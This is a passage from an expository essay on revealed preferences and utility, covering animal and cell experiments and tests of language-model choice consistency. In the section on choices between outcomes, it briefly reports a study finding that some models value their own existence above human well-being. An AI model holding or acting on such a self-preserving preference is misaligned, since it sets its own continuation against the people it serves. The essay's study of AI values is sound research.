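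The worms may benefit from a mixed diet, or from checking whether better food has appeared in the other stream. Or a worm may be unable to reverse a bend of its head quickly enough to stay in one stream. In that case, part of the fitted utility function reflects a physical limit on the worm's movement rather than its preferences.

Worms are less consistent when choosing between odours than when feeding. Katzen and colleagues report that worms' choices between pairs of attractive odours are usually transitive, but with many exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces such inconsistency to single sensory neurons in which one odour changes the response to another. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* finds that worms devalue food that is hard to eat, as economic models predict, and suggests that they do this by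 leaving some patches of food sooner than others.

### Pigeons and rats

Economists began testing individual animals in the 1970s. In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975) found that animals bought more of a good when its price fell, although large price changes for essential goods severely disrupted their behaviour.

*Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes a test on four pigeons that worked for food. Once each bird had settled into a routine, the experimenters gave it half of its usual food free and halved the food it earned per peck. A bird that had been earning 100 portions for 6,000 pecks would now get 50 portions free and another 50 for the same 6,000 pecks, so it could carry on as before. If it pecked 3,000 times, it would get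 75 portions instead of the 50 it used to get. If it pecked 8,000 times, it would get about 117 instead of 133.

A bird that started to peck more would violate WARP, because it could have had the same food for less work under the old wage but chose otherwise. All four pigeons pecked less. Tests at other wages gave similar results, except at the highest wage, where either the birds' behaviour was unstable or their preferences had changed. Kagel and Battalio could not easily find out which, because each observation at that wage took at least three months.

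They noted that an observer can check whether an animal's behaviour fits the predictions of a theory of optimization, but that a fit does not show that the animal actually calculates. To show that, the observer would need a prediction that holds only for animals that calculate, and they knew of nobody who had looked for one.

In 1991 Battalio, Kagel and Carl Kogut looked for a Giffen good, which is a good that people buy more of when its price rises. In the textbook example, a poor family lives on bread and a little meat. If bread becomes more expensive, the family can no longer afford the meat and has to fill up on even more bread.

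In this experiment, bitter quinine water stood in for bread and root beer for meat. Maloney (2002), in *Experimental Test of the Giffen Good*, reproduces the results. Six rats got all their liquid by pressing levers, and their income was the number of presses allowed each day. Each press delivered 0.05 cc of root beer or, at first, 0.1 cc of quinine water. Rat 543 made these choices.

| Presses allowed | Quinine water per press | Quinine water drunk | Root beer drunk |
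|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.10 cc | 3.90 cc | 3.55 cc |
| 75 | 0.10 cc | 5.86 cc | 0.80 cc |
| 75 | 0.15 cc | 4.74 cc | 2.18 cc |

Three of the six rats drank more quinine water when they were allowed fewer lever presses. When each press then delivered more quinine water, they drank less of it and used the presses they saved to get root beer.

The rat's three choices satisfy GARP, even though it bought less quinine water because the price fell. With these budgets, the choices could hardly have violated GARP. The last two budgets differ only in the price of quinine water, so nearly everything the rat could choose on the last budget was out of reach on the one before, and the two choices could not conflict. The first and last budget lines cross only where the rat would be drinking 10.5 cc of quinine water and almost no root beer.

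Maloney therefore applied a stricter check. A rat passed if it would have bought more of what had become cheaper, had it received just enough income to cancel the effect of the price change. Either one or all three of the Giffen rats passed, depending on how he approximated this. The experimenters had also tried a direct test, in which one of the three rats failed and the other two gave no clear result. When they repeated some of their trials, only some of the rats made the same choices again.

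The rat experiments are good evidence that animals respond to both prices and income, but weaker evidence that any one rat had a stable utility function.

### A slime mould that compares

A slime mould is a single large cell that spreads out in search of food. It has no neurons, but it reliably picks the more nourishing of two otherwise identical foods. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) asked whether a slime mould values each food in its own right or only by comparison with the other foods available.

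Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes an experiment in which starved slime moulds could choose between a preferred food and a less preferred one. When the experimenters added a third food that was worse than both, the slime moulds chose the preferred food much more often.

A fixed utility function can't explain this. If the slime mould always took the food with the highest utility, adding a worse option would make no difference. If it sometimes made mistakes, a third food could draw some choices away from the first, but it couldn't make the slime mould choose the first more often. The third food didn't reverse the slime mould's preference between the first two, but it did change the strength of that preference, even though the slime mould had little interest in it. Any rate of exchange between the first two foods would therefore also depend on which other foods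 were available.

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* connects results like this with how such systems decide. In a slime mould or an ant colony, a part that finds food draws in more of the rest, so small differences can grow. Deciding this way doesn't always lead to inconsistency. Colonies of some house-hunting ants keep the same preferences when a worse nest is added, at least in some situations.

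Inconsistent choices may not be wasteful, either. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gains food at the fastest possible rate can violate transitivity and change its choice when an inferior option appears, because the options available now can carry information about what will be available soon. Suppose a bird can choose between a large nut that takes ten minutes to open and a small seed. If it also sees a kind of berry that usually appears just before a swarm of insects, it may do best to take the seed and be ready for the swarm, even if it doesn't want the berry.

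Hunger can have a similar effect. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik studied starlings and attributed some apparent violations to the birds' internal state. If one experimental set-up leaves a bird hungrier than another, the bird may have good reasons to choose differently in the two. Hunger is then a hidden variable, like the distribution of wealth in a market, and an experimenter can use it to defend the utility claim only by measuring it.

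### Shadow prices inside a cell

A bacterium's metabolism involves constant trade-offs. It can't use a sugar molecule as building material after burning it for energy, and protein in one enzyme is unavailable for another. Biologists often study these trade-offs with flux balance analysis, where a flux is the rate at which a chemical reaction runs. They assume that the cell makes each internal substance exactly as fast as it uses it up, set upper limits on some fluxes, and calculate which fluxes would maximize an objective, usually growth.

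Each limit then has a shadow price, the extra growth the cell would get from one more unit of whatever is limited. It plays the same role as λ in Robert's hospital budget.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A cell can break down sugar in two ways. If it respires a unit of sugar, it gets 10 units of growth but ties up 7 units of protein. If it ferments the sugar, it gets only 4 units of growth but ties up just 1 unit of protein. Respiration makes better use of sugar, and fermentation makes better use of protein. Let R and F be the amounts of sugar that the cell respires and ferments, and suppose it has 70 units of protein and S units of sugar. The problem is to maximize

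10R + 4F, subject to R + F ≤ S and 7R + F ≤ 70.

| Sugar available | Respired | Fermented | Growth | Shadow price of sugar | Shadow price of protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | 9 | 7 | 118 | 3 | 1 |
| 22 | 8 | 14 | 136 | 3 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 70 | 280 | 0 | 4 |

With 5 units of sugar, the cell respires all of it and has protein to spare. Extra protein would be useless, so its price is 0. With 16 units, the cell can't respire everything, because that would take 112 units of protein. Both limits now matter, and the prices follow from the two pathways. If a and b are the prices of sugar and protein, each pathway must produce growth equal to the value of what it uses:

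a + 7b = 10 and a + b = 4.

So b = 1 and a = 3. The cell would grow equally fast if it lost one unit of sugar and gained three of protein, so its marginal rate of substitution between them is 3. With 80 units of sugar, the cell can't use it all even by fermenting, so extra sugar wouldn't speed growth and its implicit price is zero.

The substances inside the cell have prices as well. In *How enzyme economy shapes metabolic fluxes*, Liebermeister (2014) derives them as Lagrange multipliers and calls them economic potentials. In a cell that uses its enzymes as well as possible, a reaction must turn substances into more valuable ones, and the gain must cover the cost of the enzyme. If a reaction turns a substance priced at 3 into one priced at 5, at 2 units per second, the enzyme must cost 4 per second.

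This rules out some patterns of reactions. Suppose one enzyme turns X into Z while another turns Z back into X. Z would have to be worth more than X for the first enzyme to be worth making, and less than X for the second. No prices can meet both conditions. Like the diner who paid three times to end up with the original pizza, the cell uses up resources and ends where it started, though in the cell's case nobody profits. Liebermeister proves that consistent prices exist if and only if the active reactions contain no futile combination of this kind.

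Whether a combination of enzymes is futile depends on the objective the modeller chooses. If an organism needs to keep warm, two enzymes that undo each other's work may be worth the energy they use, because they release heat.

### Why a cell might waste sugar

In the example, the cell starts to ferment once it has more than 10 units of sugar. After that, the more sugar it gets, the less it respires, even though respiration extracts far more energy from each unit. Real cells do something similar, which biologists call overflow metabolism. Fast-growing *E. coli* turns some of its sugar into acetate and releases it, which looks wasteful. Many cancer cells also ferment sugar when they have enough oxygen to respire it, a pattern called the Warburg effect.

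This would be a dominated choice if sugar were the cell's only limited resource, but it no longer looks wasteful when protein is limited too. Markus Basan, Terence Hwa and colleagues concluded in 2015 that overflow in *E. coli* results from efficient allocation of protein. Others have proposed that the second limit is space in the cell membrane, or the rate at which a cell can get rid of energy. Even if they are all right that the cell is efficient, they disagree about which resource has the implicit price.

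In 2021 Jumpei Yamagishi and Tetsuhiro Hatakeyama compared overflow metabolism to Giffen behaviour. In their analogy, sugar is the cell's income, respiration is the bread, and fermentation is the meat. The cell respires less when it has enough sugar to ferment, just as the rat drank less quinine water when it could get more root beer.

The comparison also yields a prediction about prices. In the example, a unit of growth takes 0.1 units of sugar and 0.7 of protein from respiration, or 0.25 of each from fermentation. With 16 units of sugar, the cell gets 90 units of growth from respiration and 28 from fermentation. If respiration becomes less efficient, so that each unit of growth takes 0.16 units of sugar and the same amount of protein, the best plan is to get 100 units of growth from respiration and none from fermentation. The cell uses respiration more even though it now needs more sugar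 per unit of growth, because the cell no longer has sugar to spare for fermentation, which uses more sugar but less protein.

The comparison depends on a trade-off between the pathways, in which the one that saves sugar uses more protein, and on complementarity, meaning that the cell needs both resources and can't replace one with the other. If the cell could turn sugar into extra protein at a fixed rate, it would effectively have a single budget and would use whichever pathway used less of it. A rise in the price of respiration could then never make the cell respire more.

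Researchers can test the prediction by damaging respiration slightly and measuring whether a cell then respires more sugar. But the test wouldn't work if the damage raised the protein and the sugar needed for each unit of respiration's output in the same proportion. The cell in the example would then go on respiring exactly 9 units of sugar, as long as respiration was still worth using.

### Several objectives for the same cell

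The shadow prices in the example depend on the assumption that the cell is maximizing growth, which we can't test by measuring sugar or protein. Suppose another biologist thinks the cell is maximizing something else, and that it gets 8 units of this from each unit of sugar it respires and 2 from each unit it ferments. With 16 units of sugar, the best plan is still to respire 9 and ferment 7. But the prices of sugar and protein are now both 1, so a unit of sugar is worth one unit of protein instead of three.

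The two biologists would agree about everything the cell does but disagree about its prices. Any objective that values respiring a unit of sugar between one and seven times as much as fermenting it leads to the same fluxes, yet objectives in that range can imply any positive rate of exchange between sugar and protein. The two limits alone determine what the cell does, so its behavior does not reveal its prices, just as an administrator who could afford only one combination of treatments would reveal nothing about how he values his patients.

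Objectives that differ more can still agree under some conditions. A cell might maximize its growth per unit of sugar rather than its growth rate. In the example, both objectives have the cell respire all its sugar when sugar is scarce. Above 10 units, a cell maximizing its growth rate would take in more sugar and start to ferment, while one maximizing growth per unit of sugar would leave the extra alone. *Growth efficiency as a cellular objective in Eschericia coli* (2012) finds much the same in a detailed computer model of *E. coli*. It reports that when each gene is removed in turn, growth is most efficient at exactly the rate of sugar intake at which overflow begins, with a few exceptions. An observer who studied only cells short of sugar could therefore not tell the two objectives apart.

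Biologists can measure fluxes, the rates of reactions in living cells, by feeding the cells sugar with labelled carbon atoms and tracking where the labels go. They can then test which objective best predicts the measurements. In 2007 Robert Schuetz, Lars Kuepfer and Uwe Sauer compared 11 objectives with the fluxes of *E. coli* under six conditions, and no single objective worked for all six. When nutrients were scarce, the best predictions came from maximizing the yield of energy or new cell material. Maximizing energy relative to total flux worked better when the cells had plenty of sugar. Liebermeister draws the same conclusion from such comparisons, and adds that a model must include the resources a cell uses to run a flux to predict well.

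This is a problem for the utility claim. If the objective changes with the conditions, a biologist can save the claim by finding one larger objective that covers them all, and the importance of costs suggests that this objective may include them. But a biologist who picks a new objective for each condition after seeing the fluxes is doing what Shah's observer did with the twitching robot. To avoid that, the biologist has to choose the objective using some conditions and test it on others.

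### The price of information

*E. coli* swims towards food by sensing whether the concentration of certain chemicals is rising or falling. This information is useful only if it helps the bacterium predict what comes next. In *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023) asked how well the bacterium predicts, given that it must build its sensors from protein and run them on energy.

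Tjalma and colleagues were surprised to find that *E. coli* does not collect the information that would predict the future best, according to *Bacteria opt for the best price-to-quality ratio to predict the future* (2023), a summary from their research institute, AMOLF. The most recent information is the most valuable, but it also takes a lot of resources to obtain. With limited resources, a cell may predict better by collecting a larger amount of less reliable information that takes fewer resources to obtain. Suppose a fresh reading uses 6 units of energy and adds 5 units of accuracy, while an older one uses 2 and adds 3. If the gains add up, a cell with 12 units of energy can get 10 units of accuracy from fresh readings or 18 from older ones. Tjalma and colleagues conclude that *E. coli* makes the best predictions its resources allow.

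Consistent with this, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (*Nature Physics*, 2026) reports that the bacterium senses chemicals less accurately than the random arrival of molecules at its surface would allow. One possible reason is that better sensing would use too many resources, but a poor design could produce the same shortfall.

Tjalma and colleagues reached their conclusion after a simpler objective had failed, so we should be a little cautious about it. But a cell does need protein and energy to sense anything, so they did not invent these requirements to fit the behaviour. A stricter test would change the cell's supply of protein or energy and check whether its sensing changed as the theory predicts.

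### Where the efficiency comes from

In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson reported an experiment that bears directly on Wentworth's question. They grew *E. coli* on glycerol, on which it initially grew more slowly than flux balance analysis predicted it could. Over hundreds of generations, the bacteria evolved to grow at about the predicted rate.

The claim that *E. coli* maximizes growth therefore has the content that Wentworth asked for, because the biologists fixed the objective before the experiment and the prediction could have been wrong, as it was for the original strain on glycerol. Nobody could run a similar experiment on a rock, because a rock has no alternative ways of using its resources and no descendants that could use them better.

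But the experiment also suggests that the cells were not pursuing growth. If each cell had been looking for the fastest way to grow on glycerol, we might have expected it to make some progress in its own lifetime. Instead, the improvement took many generations and required only mutation and competition. If one strain divides 102 times while another divides 100 times, the ratio of the first to the second quadruples, even though no cell has compared two ways of living. When Wentworth pointed out that nobody can use trades to take the energy a bacterium wastes, one reader replied that its competitors can, in effect, and that they remove waste over generations rather than within a single cell's life.

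Selection can produce systems that adapt during their own lives. *E. coli* switches enzymes on and off as its food changes, and the worms in the experiment learned to prefer the better food within a day. This ability to adapt is better evidence of a goal than efficiency alone. But a cell that responds well to the foods its ancestors met may respond badly to a new one, as *E. coli* at first did to glycerol.

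Selection doesn't always favour what is best for the population, either. Suppose two strains follow the example with sugar and protein. One takes in 10 units of sugar an hour, respires all of it and grows by 100 units. The other takes in 16 units, ferments some of it and grows by 118. From a supply of 1,600 units, the slower strain alone would produce 16,000 units of growth, and the faster strain alone only 11,800. If they share the supply, the faster strain still wins, because it eats the sugar that the slower strain leaves. Thomas Pfeiffer, Stefan Schuster and Sebastian Bonhoeffer explored this conflict in 2001. A biologist would think the winning strain wasteful if they measured only its growth per unit of sugar, but efficient if they measured how fast each cell grew.

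## Tests on language models

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It produces answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can test its choices much as they test a shopper's, and far more easily than they could test worms. A model doesn't get full, and if every question starts a new conversation, it has no access to its earlier answers.

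In a budget test, the prompt (the text the model receives) states a budget and the prices of several goods, then asks how much of each to buy. For example, it might say that a buyer has $100, bread costs $2 and cheese costs $5. The researcher records the answer as a purchase, changes the prices and asks again. After many rounds, the researcher checks the purchases against GARP and calculates their CCEI, a score from 0 to 1 for how close they come to satisfying it.

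The first such study, by Chen and colleagues in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. They gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, food, and money shared with others. According to Andrews, its average consistency score (CCEI) was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people scored in similar experiments. But there were only two goods, and a model that always spent half its money on each would score exactly 1 at any prices.

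The prompt also has to specify the role in which the model is choosing. A model can answer as a student in one conversation and as a retired banker in the next, and their choices shouldn't be tested as if one shopper had made them. Andrews therefore suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within the batch. A contradiction caused by rewording a question still counts as a violation. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models considerably less consistent. A score therefore describes a model and a prompt together. The researcher also has to choose the roles in advance, because otherwise they could attribute any contradiction to a change of role.

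### Choices between outcomes

Other studies drop the budget and ask a model to choose between two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair was presented in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

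Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function with some randomness in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is 1 unit better than y on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time.

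Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random answers. Larger models were also more decisive. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" as the models grow, and report that some models put more value on their own existence than on human well-being.

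However, a lack of cycles is weaker evidence for a utility function than it sounds. A model that always picked the longer sentence would also never produce a cycle. If three outcomes differ greatly in value, even a model with very noisy choices will usually rank them the same way. An implicit price describes how a system trades off small changes, so the utility claim needs evidence about options that are close in value.

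In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. For the parrot, a worse version might be a sick parrot and a better one a parrot that is already tame. If a model prefers the ordinary parrot to some other outcome, it should also prefer the tame one to that outcome. They had another model check that the seven versions in each set were ranked correctly from worst to best, and kept the 100 sets that passed.

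They then had the model choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A set passes against a statement if the model picks each version at least as often as any worse one. The table gives the share of set-statement pairs that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, which is text the model writes to work through the question before answering.

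| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one. This suggests that consistency does not simply grow with scale.

The pass rates make the models look worse than they are, because one changed answer out of 20 can fail a whole set. If each of the six steps from worst to best had a 5 percent chance of going the wrong way, about a quarter of the sets would fail. But the test is lenient on a model that always answers "A", which would pick every version exactly 10 times out of 20 and pass everything. Ajayi and colleagues also measure whether the choices follow an upward trend, which should expose such a model.

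The two studies may both be right, because a model can rank very different outcomes reliably and still be unreliable about small improvements. But an observer can't infer precise rates of exchange from such a model's choices.

### Utilities inside the model

With a person, an economist has to infer the strength of a preference from choices. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it might produce next, and for some models anyone can read these scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat the scores as utilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i, the model produces that token with probability

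P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum covers all tokens and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Suppose only "A" and "B" have a real chance and A's score is 1 higher. The model then answers "A" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. (An observer who judged the strength of the preference by how often the model chose A would think it had grown.)

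Buchanan and Foster prove that this formula is identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which a chooser maximizes a utility with a random part. The proof covers every language model that uses the formula, including one whose scores are nonsense, so it isn't evidence that any language model has preferences. Evidence of preferences has to come from comparing scores across prompts.

Their options were investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. Twelve models had to choose by producing a single letter, with no reasoning. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse in both respects. Their choices were mostly transitive too. The lowest score, 0.857, belonged to Claude 4.5 Haiku. (The paper's text gives the minimum as 0.957, but its table has the lower figure.)

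The same models were easily swayed by things that shouldn't matter.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

The third column comes from prompts in which A and B were the same portfolio. A model that chose each letter half the time would score 1, and one that chose A 90 percent of the time would score 0.2. Most of the models nearly always chose the same letter. The last column shows how the odds between two portfolios changed when the researchers added a third that was worse than both. A score of 1 means the odds didn't change, and a score of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Slime moulds reacted to a worse third food in a similar way.

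A model's habit of favouring a letter can decide a choice between different portfolios, although it does no harm when the portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster argue. Suppose the label "A" adds 2 to an option's score, and portfolio X is worth 1 more to the model than portfolio Y. The option labelled "A" then leads by 3 if it is X and by 1 if it is Y. The researchers correct for this by taking half the difference between the two leads, which gives 1, the true advantage of X. But the model will still usually choose whichever portfolio is labelled "A". The high transitivity scores therefore describe an average over both orders, not the answer someone gets by asking the model once, much as the GARP result for worms described an average worm.

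The averaged scores do imply prices for risk. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, but β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3. We can turn these numbers into rates of exchange. For a portfolio with a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent, one more point of standard deviation would have to come with about 0.2 points of extra return for Qwen and 0.9 for Ministral. An investor who left the decision to a model would thus be accepting a price for risk that the model's developer may never have chosen.

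### Asking the same thing in two ways

If a model has one utility function, its answers to different kinds of question should be consistent with each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by describing a person's tastes to a model and asking how many dollars that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room.

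Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $300 for a morning flight and $380 for an evening one. The morning ticket costs $250 and the evening ticket $310, so the traveller would gain $50 from the first and $70 from the second. The price of the evening ticket could therefore rise by $20 before the traveller stopped preferring it. The researchers also asked directly how much that price could rise. If the model's average answer is $45, no single set of dollar values can fit all three answers.

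Ford and colleagues put 300 questions to each of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and asked each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. They divided the questions into nine groups and found the dollar values that best fit each group. Five of the models failed the test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 failed it in four. The best-fitting values missed the average answers for flights and apartments by 2 to 6 percent of the price, and those for hotels by 19 to 45 percent.

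Qwen had the largest average error on hotels, so its answers may have varied too much for the test to detect many of the disagreements. Its four failures therefore don't mean it is the most consistent model.

In 2 to 12.5 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers. A travel assistant that relied on such answers could book a different flight depending on how its programmer had phrased the question. The test assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the traveller. It also concerns the models' judgments about somebody else, so it doesn't show that a model's own preferences, if it has any, are inconsistent. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people might do no better.

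Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to questions about general principles with their choices in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and added related concrete scenarios. The probability that a model's answer followed a given principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions.

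Some of these differences aren't inconsistencies, though. In one example, GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but refused to swerve into two people to save five. All three answers fit any single price between 2.5 and 5 deaths per person killed, although Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the principle. For example, if killing one person is as bad as letting three die, killing one to save five is worth it and killing two is not.

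Another example is harder to defend. GPT agreed that people put looks before money when they choose a partner. When it answered as Peter, it picked the better-looking of two women, but when it answered as Kate, it picked the richer of two men. It explained Kate's choice by her wish for a compatible partner and never mentioned her sex, the only thing the researchers had changed about the chooser. Peter and Kate could have different utility functions, but GPT's explanation left out what had changed its answer.

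Economists usually contrast what people say with what they do. Here, both the stated and the "revealed" preferences come from answers about imaginary situations, so the "revealed" ones are further from behaviour than preferences inferred from a shopper's purchases.

### Consistency from training

Developers can train models to be consistent rather than wait for consistency to appear. Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI as a penalty. A computer would generate budgets, the model would divide them, and training would adjust the model to reduce the penalty. No human would have to supply correct answers, because the test only compares the model's answers with one another. Andrews reports no experiments of this kind.

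One limit of the proposal, as Andrews points out, is that a perfectly consistent model may have a terrible objective. It may also have a trivial one. A model might most easily bring the penalty down to zero by spending half the money on each good every time, or by spending all of it on whichever good the prompt lists first, if the order never changes. A developer who saw only the score couldn't tell either habit from a considered preference.

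Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, also object on practical grounds that the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that CCEI scores depend a lot on the design of the test. They instead changed the training data for Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers and isn't a language model. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each making 50 purchases of three goods. For each shopper, a computer proposed random baskets and kept only those that didn't violate GARP when added to the earlier ones. By Afriat's theorem, each shopper's purchases therefore fit some utility function, even though the method didn't require specifying one.

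After training on the invented shoppers, Chronos-2 was better at predicting the choices of 154 real people in an experiment. Its error fell by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over the next 5, 10 or 15. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, but people seem to be close enough to consistent for the theory to help predict their choices. Part of the gain could also come from learning that purchases have to add up to the budget, which Chronos-2 would have learned just as well from inconsistent shoppers. Its forecasts now look more like the choices of a utility maximizer even though it isn't buying anything, so a system can learn the pattern of consistent choice purely to predict others.

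Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) directly on a utility function. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the gap in scores implied by a chosen value of β and trained the model towards that gap. On pairs not used in training, they measured a β of 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Training also nearly removed the model's tendency to favour one letter. But the more risk-averse version became more sensitive to a worse third option (its score fell from 0.92 to 0.80).

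This utility function is not trivial, because two numbers, β and a scale factor, predict the model's answers to new questions, while Shah's function for the twitching robot could predict nothing new. A developer put it there, but that doesn't settle whether it is evidence of a goal, since natural selection put efficient growth into *E. coli*. A better test is how far the trait extends beyond what the training rewarded. Buchanan and Foster trained the model to choose between portfolios in a certain format and then tested it on portfolios in the same format. If the model had also become more cautious about choosing a medical treatment or deleting files, that would be some evidence of a general aim to avoid risk. The result shows only that fine-tuning can produce a chosen price for risk in one kind of question.

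Consistency is more informative when nobody trained for it. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for forecasting real events accurately. The model's probabilities also became more consistent with one another, which left a trader less room to exploit them. This resembles the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes, because contradictory forecasts can't all be accurate. But the pressure came from the developers' decision to reward accuracy, so the result reflects their goal and leaves open whether the model had any goal.

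### Three explanations for a pass

When a language model passes a consistency test, it may have a stable preference, it may be imitating textbook answers, or the test may have been too easy. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart because they predict different results.

If the test is too easy, simple rules will also pass it. For language models, the rules to try include spending equally on every good, always picking the first option, and choosing at random.

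Imitation is a particular worry with language models because their training text includes economics textbooks and exercises. A model trained on thousands of problems about returns and standard deviations may simply recall as a fact that a better portfolio has more return and less risk. Such imitation should work best when a question looks like a textbook exercise, and less well when the researcher presents the same trade-off in a story about planting crops or planning a journey.

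A stable preference should stay the same when the wording, order or setting changes, or when an option that nobody would want is added. Models rank portfolios in much the same way across many prompts, once researchers average out the order of the options. But changing the order, adding a worse option or asking for a dollar figure in a different way often changes their answers. The evidence so far gives reasonable support for an approximate ranking within one kind of question, and much less for a single utility function that covers several kinds.

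Reasoning made the models tested by Ajayi and colleagues more consistent, and Andrews cites similar results from a test of the axioms for choices among gambles. A model that reasons might be working out what it prefers, or it might be recognizing the test and recalling how a rational person is supposed to answer. Either would raise its consistency score. If the imitation held up perfectly in every setting, no choice test could detect it, and researchers would have to look at how the model produces its choices.

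### Choices that use something up

In all these tests of preference, the models' choices were hypothetical. A model that "spent" $100 on bread had no less of anything afterwards, whereas the rats in Kagel's laboratory ran out of lever presses and the worms used up pumps.

Language models do have limited resources, including output tokens, time, and uses of tools such as search engines. *TRIAGE* (2026) comes closer to testing how they use such resources. Twenty models had to plan which of several tasks to attempt, in what order, and how much of a shared budget to set aside for each.

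The models divided the budget among tasks badly. In 1,143 plans made with a reduced budget, 80 percent of the chosen tasks received less than they needed, typically about a quarter of the amount required. The researchers then changed only how each plan divided its budget, keeping the tasks, their order and the total the same.

| How the budget was divided | Efficiency score |
|---|---|
| As the model had planned | −0.57 |
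| Equally among the chosen tasks | −0.13 |
| By each task's measured cost, plus 20 percent | +0.12 |
| As planned, but without enforcing the limits | +0.21 |

Even dividing the resources equally worked better than the models' own plans. Using measurements of the resources each task needed improved the results for all twenty models. An observer who inferred implicit prices from the original plans would therefore get them wrong, because those plans reflect both how much each task mattered and mistaken estimates of the resources it would need. Robert, the hospital administrator, would look just as inconsistent if he valued every life equally but had the wrong prices for his dialysis machines.

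*TRIAGE* tests how well models plan, not whether their choices satisfy GARP. To test GARP, a researcher could give a model a task that needs both web searches and calculations, charge for both from a single budget, and vary the two prices between runs. The model would have to know the prices in advance, and running out of budget would have to stop it from finishing the task. Otherwise there would be no reason to think the budget mattered to the model, and so no reason to use it as Wentworth's measuring stick. Even if the model spent its budget consistently under these conditions, its rates of exchange might come entirely from the task the researcher set.

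## What choices cannot show about goals

Suppose an ice cream seller's choices pass every consistency test, and an observer has worked out all her implicit prices. She would give up two coins payable on a sunny day for one coin payable on a rainy day. She may think rain is twice as likely as sun. Or she may think the two are equally likely but need money twice as badly when it rains, because nobody buys her ice cream. Every bet she makes on the weather fits both explanations.

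### Beliefs and needs

Let p be the probability of rain, and let x and y be the coins she will have in rain and in sun. If she maximizes expected utility, she maximizes

p·u(x) + (1 − p)·v(y),

where u is the utility of money in rain and v its utility in sun. The price of a rainy-day coin in sunny-day coins is the ratio of the slopes, just as it was for bread and cheese:

p·u′(x) / [(1 − p)·v′(y)].

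The implicit price of money in each state is therefore the probability of that state multiplied by what an extra coin is worth there.

| Chance of rain | Worth of an extra coin in rain | Worth of an extra coin in sun | Price of a rainy-day coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

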